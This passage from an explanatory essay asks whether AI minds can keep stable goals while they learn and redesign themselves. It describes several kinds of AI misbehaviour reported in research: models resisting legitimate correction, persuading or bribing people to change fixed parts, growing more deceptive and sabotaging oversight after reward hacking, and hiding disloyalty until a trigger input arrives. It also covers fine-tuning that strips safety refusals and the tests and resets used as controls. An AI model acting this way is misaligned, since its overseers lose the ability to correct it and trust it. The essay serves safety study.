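Language models have similar paths. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with two different training algorithms. They found low-loss paths between versions trained with the same algorithm or with different ones, although a straight line between two versions crosses a region of high loss. For a simple two-layer network, they proved that the solutions consistent with one algorithm form a single connected region if the network is wide enough. They also constructed a narrow network whose perfect solutions fall into separate pieces, much as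 the neutral sets of RNA shapes do.

For networks that do a task equally well, these results support the first two steps of the hopeful argument, but networks with equal loss may still have different goals. Two networks can make equally few errors on their training data and behave differently elsewhere. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that blending the weights of differently trained models could improve performance on unfamiliar data, so the networks along a path are not interchangeable. The paths also come from a deliberate search that repairs the network as it goes, whereas a population whose weights changed at random would have no such guide.

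### Random changes and learned changes

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest equivalent to mutational robustness. They took four open language models already trained to refuse harmful requests, shifted each model's weights in random directions, and gave the altered models 80 harmful requests. Small shifts left the refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance the refusals collapsed abruptly, although the models still wrote fluently. The researchers call the region where refusals persist a "safety basin", and found that larger models have wider ones.

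In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too. For one model with seven billion weights, they showed with 99% confidence that moving the weights a given small distance left the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. But a short move in the most damaging direction they could find ruined every ability they tested.

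Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, fell between these extremes. When the new examples resembled the original training data, the model behaved much as it did under random changes. Ten training steps on harmful examples destroyed its refusals but left its other abilities intact. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. *AsFT* (2025) likewise finds that the basin is much narrower in harmful directions than along the direction in which safety training had moved the weights.

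A model can thus be very fragile under training even if it is very robust to random changes in its weights. Random change is the right test for an RNA molecule but a poor one for a mind that learns, because learning pushes the weights in particular directions, some of which lead straight out of the basin.

### Nearby networks with different abilities

The third step is that minds with the same goal differ in what they can learn or invent next. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) provides some evidence that networks with similar weights at least differ in what they can do. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and tested the variants on reasoning tasks. Larger models had a larger share of variants that did better than the original. In a test of 500 variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story-writing and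 chemistry, the variants that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others.

A smaller experiment suggests that the variety comes from varied training data. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves. When they trained it on several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, but when they trained it only on straight lines, the changes produced hardly any variety. The network trained on straight lines was robust but had similar neighbours, like an RNA shape whose sequences all border on the same few shapes.

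*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of this variety lies in the weights. Gan and Isola had raised accuracy substantially by combining their best 50 variants by majority vote. Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but also got them without changing the weights. They gave each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some words over others, selected the best copies on a small test, and combined their answers by vote. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights.

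Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, though they do not rule out useful structure near the original weights. A partial replication in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests caution. For each of 18 models, the researchers made 300 random variants and kept the 20 that scored best on a set of mathematics problems. In 12 of the models, some of these variants still beat the original on new problems, but on average only a fifth of the selected variants did.

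For a population of minds, it may not matter whether useful variety comes from the weights or from how a model selects its words. But these experiments measured what the variants could already do, not what they could later learn. They also did not test whether a variant that was better at mathematics still refused harmful requests, and the hopeful argument depends on that combination.

### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

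Emergent misalignment is evidence that some abilities and values are coupled. It occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes.

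*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

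According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained nearly the same flawed code as the examples that produced the effect, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the skill of writing it.

Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and correct advice caused none. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it examples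 to imitate. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

Such rates are hard to compare across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that they depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that a model may give bad answers just because training has made it less competent. They therefore tested eight open models on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. The effect is real, since controls trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of it. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

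The contrast between insecure and educational code is less well established. In Nadaf's own experiment on a model with 14 billion weights, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. He found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but it did not appear in the finished models' answers.

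### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues split a model's internal activity into many features and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in aligned models. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agents.

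Nadaf's results suggest that this structure exists before the bad training begins. He had an ordinary model process the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. He did this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and the differences largely overlapped. Blocking this pattern throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model before any training on bad advice made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

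Another explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which the broadly misaligned solution was more stable and had a lower loss than one confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how fast the model learned over the course of training. In terms of the grid, they were looking for a mind with the new ability and the old goal. Their conference abstract reports that none of 29 schedules produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and was better aligned elsewhere. They tried only one model and one subject, so such a mind may still exist.

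*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from data. That claim is compatible with both explanations, since a model could generalise through a shared internal pattern. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data.

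Whatever the cause, a feature that affects behaviour on many subjects resembles a pleiotropic gene. Training that changes the feature for one purpose also changes everything else it influences, so at least some moves on the real map look like those on the coupled grid.

But emergent misalignment mostly comes from training on bad material. Training on correct advice and secure code did not cause it, so the experiments do not show that every new skill endangers a model's values. Training on useful tasks can still teach a model bad behavior by accident. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A population that rewards its minds for results could produce such changes without anyone intending to teach anything harmful.

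### Values that return or resist

Earlier training can limit how far later training changes a model's values. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes an effect called elasticity, in which a model disturbed by further training tends to forget what it learned from small datasets sooner than what it learned from large ones. The effect is stronger in larger models and in those with larger original datasets. Alignment training uses far less data than the original training on general text, so its effects tend to be lost first. Elasticity would therefore protect a population's goals only if they came from the bulk of the training and not from a brief final stage.

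Wang and colleagues found that misalignment can be as easy to reverse as alignment. About 200 good examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. But good behaviour on a test does not prove that the cause is gone. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempted remedies only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues, much as cryptic variation in biology shows its effects only under certain conditions.

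Earlier training can leave other hidden differences. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models in one direction and then reversed the training until their behaviour matched the starting point. The models still assigned a higher probability to the earlier training data than the original model did, and those with more of the earlier training relearned it faster. Two models can therefore behave alike and differ in what they will learn next, as the hopeful argument requires, but here the difference concerns their values.

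*Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because fine-tuning can easily damage a model's safety behaviour, yet the same model ignores a legitimate instruction to change a particular decision. Fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance. The goals of a population of AI minds could therefore be hard to correct deliberately and still change during ordinary learning.

### Storing a goal separately

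The separate goal component that Forethought's report considers would make a mind more like the independent grid, but present language models do not seem to have one. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for one in five open models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the weights had moved most, then tested whether those directions controlled only safety.

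In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change along the safety directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. In another experiment, they kept only the part of the change along those directions. After harmful training, this preserved more of the harmful behaviour than keeping changes in random directions did, and after mathematical training it preserved more of the mathematical skill. Training seems to have a large effect along these directions, whatever it teaches.

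Researchers have found features that control misalignment, but a feature can control a behaviour without being separate from everything else. When Nadaf blocked the reckless pattern during training, he prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Blocking worked only when he applied it to the model's internal activity. The equivalent restriction on changes to the weights had no effect, leaving misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it.

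Ponkshe and colleagues tested only for separation along straight directions, so a more complicated kind of separation might exist. Their models were also small, with at most seven billion weights, and nobody had designed them to keep values apart from skills. A population that designs its own successors could try to build minds with a separate goal component. Error correction could then preserve that component exactly, but the rest of the mind would still have to work out what the goal means in the world it knows.

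### When the goal's concepts change

A mind's ontology, the model of the world it uses to predict the results of its actions, can change so much that its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent still has its original goal but cannot tell which states satisfy it.

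An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its own sensations, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one, and then calculates

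value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability of correspondence × old value)

To find the correspondence, the agent looks for a translation in each direction that lets it use either model to reproduce the other's predictions. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The closer the result is to the new model's prediction, the better the translations. The two models should also predict the same observations.

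De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table gives his best translation, with rounded probabilities. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second of the original four cells.

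| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over well because the right-hand end is easy to recognise in both models. The other goal becomes less clear because the new middle cell half satisfies it, and the old goal doesn't determine whether that is correct.

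De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. His program also settled on several different translations when it started from different random guesses, and he reported the best of ten runs. Identical minds using such a method could therefore end up with different goals after the same discovery, even if each had a perfect copy of the original goal. A population could reduce this risk by comparing translations and adopting the best one for every mind, provided that its measure of a good translation matched the original goal's purpose.

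Any such translation depends on the old and new models being similar. De Blanc expects some similarity because both describe the same reality, but a discovery like quantum physics can leave little of the old model's structure. A mind's goal could therefore be hardest to preserve through the discoveries that change its concepts most, even when the goal is stored separately and copied without error.

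## Ways to hold goals fixed, and what each costs

A population of AI minds could try to keep its goals in at least four ways. It could copy whole minds exactly, protect a separate goal component while the rest of the mind learns, let minds learn but test and reset them, or allow goals to change slowly under rules.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | Where novelty comes from | How goal drift could enter | What innovation is lost |
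|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The whole mind | What each copy learns while it runs | Learning between one copying and the next | Nearly everything that has to outlast a single copy |
| Protected goal component | The stored goal | Learning in the rest of the mind | The rest of the mind misreads the goal or works around it | Discoveries that do not fit the goal's concepts |
| Tests, supervision and resets | A trusted earlier version | Learning and redesign between resets | Changes that the tests miss | Good changes that fail the tests, and skills that take too long to learn |
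| Slow change under rules | A limit on the speed of change | Learning and redesign, including new goals | Many small steps in the same direction | Designs too complex for the mind to predict |

### Exact copying

If every new mind is an exact copy of a trusted original, error correction can preserve the original's goal along with everything else. The copies can still apply what the original knew to new cases, and they may learn while they run. But the population loses what they learn unless they pass it on, and a copy that includes new knowledge is no longer exact.

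A library where copies record their discoveries for new copies to read would be a partial solution. Reading is a form of learning, so it could still change a copy's goal, but each copy would start from the original goal instead of inheriting its predecessor's changes. Each copy would have to spend time catching up, and that time would grow with the library.

Forethought considers an extreme version, in which an institution halts technological and social change so that it never has to apply its goals to an unfamiliar case. Forethought is especially confident that a civilization on Earth could keep its values for millions of years this way. But if progress stopped too early, the civilization might never be able to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

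### When only some copies are locked

Each mind could also produce some exact copies and some redesigned successors. Kenneth Harris models such a population in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He places all possible AI programs on a branching tree, where each program designs its successors with certain probabilities. The tree is directed, so no lineage returns to an earlier design, whereas a mutated RNA letter can mutate back. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources humans allocate to its descendants.

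A program with high fitness may still design poor successors. Harris therefore measures long-term success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after *s* generations)^(1/*s*) as *s* increases

Suppose one lineage triples in its first generation and then stays the same size, while another grows by 10% in every generation. Their exponents are 1 and 1.1, and the second lineage overtakes the first in the twelfth generation.

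The tree structure alone doesn't guarantee that fitness rises. If every program designs only slightly worse successors, fitness falls forever. Harris therefore assumes that every program has at least some minimum probability of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only more copies of itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any lineage can reach.

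To see why, suppose the highest possible fitness is 2 and one in ten offspring of an unlocked program is a locked copy. An unlocked program with a fitness of 2 leaves, on average, 1.8 unlocked offspring and 0.2 locked ones. A locked copy with a fitness of 1.9 leaves 1.9 locked offspring, so its line grows faster. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, and the fittest of them displace the rest.

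The condition that secures high fitness also leads to a population almost entirely of programs that design nothing new. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked copies, but the theorem no longer holds. In this example, programs with very low fitness could then repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population.

The theorem is about fitness, so it does not prove that goals persist. Two programs with different goals can be equally fit, or either can be fitter. Suppose the founding program has goal X and a fitness of 1, and one of its descendants has goal Y and a fitness of 1.5. Locked copies with goal Y will then displace those with goal X, even though every copy keeps its own goal.

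Harris also considers what happens if humans allocate resources based on both how useful a program is and how well it deceives them. If the two traits evolve independently and contribute additively to fitness, both reach their highest possible values. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving human evaluators would no longer bring them more resources.

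The model leaves out communication, alliances and strategic competition. Its programs cannot change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people, and they cannot merge their code. Communication could matter a lot for goals, since a mind that persuades others can spread its goal without having descendants.

### A protected goal component

Protecting only the goal would allow much more innovation, as when bacteria mutated one gene rapidly but not the rest of the genome. Current language models do not seem to have a separate goal component, but future designers might build one.

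The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that this would work in systems at or above the human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that the adaptable parts of such a system would often find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe someone to change the parts it could not change itself. He adds that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them may not be coherent.

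Goertzel offers these as strong intuitions and does not test them, but the first is easy to imagine. Suppose a mind's protected goal forbids deceiving customers, and the rest of the mind learns from sales figures. The mind could gradually come to classify misleading advertisements as honest, even though the stored goal had not changed. Designers could prevent this by also protecting the mind's concept of deception and the concepts underlying it. But each addition to the protected part reduces what the mind can learn.

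### Tests, supervision and resets

Forethought's report describes how an institution might let its AI systems learn while limiting the effect on their goals. It would often reset systems with short tasks to a well-tested version. Systems that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had changed less, and the institution would repeatedly test their loyalty. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and have them compare their conclusions.

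In research, for example, one AI might spend a long time on a problem while copies that had seen much less of it approved each new idea or design. The copies might not be able to judge every step, but they could stop anything catastrophic. If several testers suspected that a dangerous argument had changed the others' goals, the institution could reset the tested system and its testers.

Forethought concedes that an institution cannot act competently if it constantly resets every system. A reset removes useful experience along with unwanted changes, and some evidence suggests the two are hard to separate. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents built on several language models sometimes behaved unsafely when they could consult a memory of past successes and failures, but none did without it. *SEABench* (2026) tests for similar changes, which can occur without any attacker when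 an agent adapts to succeed at its tasks or satisfy its users.

Tests could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input that testers cannot produce but it can recognise, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise today. Forethought suggests supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, or inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Testing is easiest when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. The institution can always meet this condition if it never improves its AI. To allow improvement, it could have several testers examine each slightly stronger system. Progress would then depend on how large a gap in capability the testers could handle.

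Resets also raise an ethical problem. Forethought notes that frequent resets and some of the tests would be seriously wrong if done to human minds, and that AI minds might matter morally too. The report leaves open whether minds could be designed so that resets do not harm them. If resets do harm AI minds, a population that cares about its members could not use resets as a routine safeguard.

### How small errors add up

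An illustrative calculation shows how reliable the tests would need to be. Suppose 90% of proposed changes preserve a mind's goal, and tests catch 99% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 preserve the goal and 100 alter it. The tests accept all of the first group and one of the second, so 1 in 901 accepted changes, or about 0.11%, alters the goal. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 accepted changes is

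(900/901)^1000 ≈ 0.33

The table shows the effect of a more robust goal or a better test.

| Proposed changes that preserve the goal | Goal-altering changes that tests catch | Accepted changes that alter the goal | Chance that the goal survives 1,000 accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.11% | 33% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 89% |

Making goal-altering proposals ten times rarer therefore helps about as much as making the tests miss a tenth as many of them. Neither is enough for very long periods. Even in the second row, the goals have only about a 36% chance of lasting through 10,000 changes.

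Rejecting more changes does not necessarily protect the goal. If the tests in the first row also rejected half of the good changes, 1 in 451 accepted changes would alter the goal, and the chance that it stayed the same through 1,000 accepted changes would fall to 11%. The population would have to consider about twice as many proposals to get the same number of improvements, and each extra proposal is another chance for the tests to miss a change that alters the goal.

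The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Repair would improve the odds, for example if auditors later found the change and restored an earlier version. The independence assumption is probably too optimistic, because a test that can't detect one kind of change will miss it every time.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even with a test that measures its target perfectly. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, and so score 0. If each update makes the program fast at one task and breaks another, then after five updates its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks. Every update is approved because the test does not count the slow solutions that are lost. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

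This example concerns ability, but a test of goals could fail in the same way. If the test covered only short conversations, successors could behave better and better in them while their conduct over longer periods got worse.

### The price of stricter tests

A population could make its tests stricter with every change, so that the total risk stays within a fixed limit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide a single error budget among all the tests a system will ever undergo. With a total budget *δ*, test number *k* may wrongly approve a change with probability

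*δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1))

These shares never add up to more than *δ*, however many tests there are. If *δ* is 5%, the first test may use 2.5% and the tenth only about 0.05%. The method protects one chosen measure of performance. To use it for goals, the population would need a reliable score for how well a mind keeps its goal.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chose settings for numerical calculations. When the program adopted changes after a brief screening, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, and final performance was slightly better, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% error rate did just as well in this case with less work.

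The main drawback is that stricter tests miss more improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with a 5% error rate detected a small real gain 29% of the time. At the stricter error rate for the tenth test, the detection rate fell below 5%. They also prove that if each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of changes the system will ever accept is finite. The method also requires a verifier that the system cannot rewrite, which excludes one part of the system from self-improvement.

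Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about tests that cannot cleanly separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the population requires the chance of accepting an unsafe change to fall steadily, for example in proportion to 1/*n*² for the *n*th change, the chance of accepting a safe one falls so fast that the expected number of improvements is finite, even if proposals never end. Some slower schedules avoid this limit but still allow relatively few improvements over any realistic period.

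In Scrivens's example, a test that accepts no more than one in a million unsafe changes can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. This assumes that safe and unsafe changes are hard to distinguish, with average test scores only one standard deviation apart. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, the test could accept up to about 40,000 in a million safe changes. The number of safe changes a strict test can accept therefore depends heavily on how well the population can measure what it wants to preserve.

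Proof could avoid this drawback. One of Scrivens's methods calculates how far a model's weights can move before its behaviour could cross a safety boundary, and accepts only smaller changes. In a test on small add-on weights for GPT-2, it accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, although the guarantee relied on an estimate of the model's sensitivity. The method works when the boundary is exactly defined, but it would be much harder to apply to a goal such as honesty.

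No automatic test can be perfect for every possible program. Moser and colleagues prove this with a program that runs the test on itself, then works badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A test that accepts only changes with a valid proof of improvement avoids bad changes, but it misses infinitely many good ones. These worst-case results do not rule out good tests for limited kinds of change.

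Limits on the designs themselves may also be necessary. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that a self-modifying agent keeps certain general guarantees about learning from data only if the predictors it can ever adopt are capped in complexity. To keep these guarantees, a population would have to reject any successor above the cap, even one that would have worked.

### Goals that change slowly

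Goertzel prefers to give a mind a metagoal, which is a goal about how to manage its other goals. His goal-stability metagoal requires each change in the mind's goals to be smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed factor. If *G*(*t*) stands for the goals at time *t* and *d* measures how far apart two sets of goals are, the rule is

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), with *c* less than 1

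For example, suppose *c* is 0.5 and the mind's goals have just moved by a distance of 1. The next changes must be smaller than 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the goals can never move more than 1 further in total. In practice, Goertzel expects random disturbances to make the changes settle at a small, steady size instead of shrinking to nothing. These small changes could accumulate, because the rule compares the mind's goals only with its most recent ones and doesn't pull them back towards the original.

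Goertzel calls the other version moderated goal evolution. The mind can keep changing its goals, but by no more than a set amount in each period. This would let it adapt if its original goals became impossible to achieve or no longer made sense.

Limiting how fast goals can change does not limit how far they can eventually move. Suppose each step can move a mind's goals by at most 1% of the distance to some very different goal. If the steps go in random directions, the mind will typically need about 10,000 of them to move that far. If they all go in the same direction, it needs only 100. Selection and learning can both push goals persistently in one direction, so slow change would give a population time to notice the trend but would not stop it. A population could also limit the total distance from the original goal, but it would then be holding something fixed again.

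Goertzel lists several ways his metagoals could fail. The mind might devote too little effort to them, the world might disturb its goals too strongly, or its measure of distance might miss an important difference. In the more flexible versions, the mind can also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, as long as these change slowly too. Goertzel bases his arguments on theorems about processes that settle into a stable state. He only sketches how the theorems would apply to an AI mind, and he presents the result as a way to improve the odds.

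He also suggests combining the two metagoals. A mind would let its goals evolve when that was safe and hold them stable when it was too uncertain. If its goals remained badly unsatisfied, or if survival or growth seemed impossible, it could relax the limits or set them aside. This would make the mind more adaptable, but it would also remove the protection when the pressure to change was greatest, so a population under threat could give up its original goal to survive.

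Slow change also limits innovation. To keep future changes within a limit, a mind has to predict how a redesign will affect its goals, so Goertzel expects such minds to avoid becoming too complex to analyze themselves. He regards the resulting self-understanding as a benefit, but such a mind would also have to reject designs that might work well for reasons it cannot yet understand.

### What a fixed goal rules out

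A fixed goal need not rule out new methods. A population whose goal is to cure disease can adopt any drug, experiment or theory that helps. But it loses good methods that fail its tests, or that its minds have no time to learn between resets.

New concepts are a bigger problem because they can make the old goal ambiguous, as when the AI had to decide whether voting through AI advisers was still democracy. Forethought notes that an institution very afraid of goal drift could avoid such questions by refusing to investigate certain technologies or philosophical ideas. It could keep even an incoherent set of values this way, but it would miss whatever it would have discovered.

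Moral learning is the hardest to combine with a fixed goal, because it can show that the goal itself is wrong. A population that had permanently adopted the moral views common in 1700 would still accept slavery. It might become far better at medicine and engineering without ever correcting that mistake. Tests and supervision could make matters worse because, as Forethought acknowledges, they can suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those nearly everyone would want to avoid.

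The case for keeping goals correctable is strongest when whoever sets them is unsure of them. Fixing goals too early may be irreversible, so a population that is unsure can wait and fix them later. It can also settle them gradually. Forethought describes a society that first protects itself from disaster, then reflects for hundreds of years, and makes its values harder to change as it grows more confident in them.

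Correctable goals are risky too, because any procedure for changing a goal can also let in mistakes or manipulation. People may want some things, such as basic human rights, to stay protected whatever later generations decide. Forethought also argues that some stability may be necessary to stop a group with bad values from making those values permanent.

One compromise in Forethought's report is an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The population would keep the procedure fixed and let the goal change through it. Its supervisors could no longer treat every new goal as an error, so they would have to check how the change came about, including whether the voters had accurate information and whether the minds that reflected had been free to disagree.
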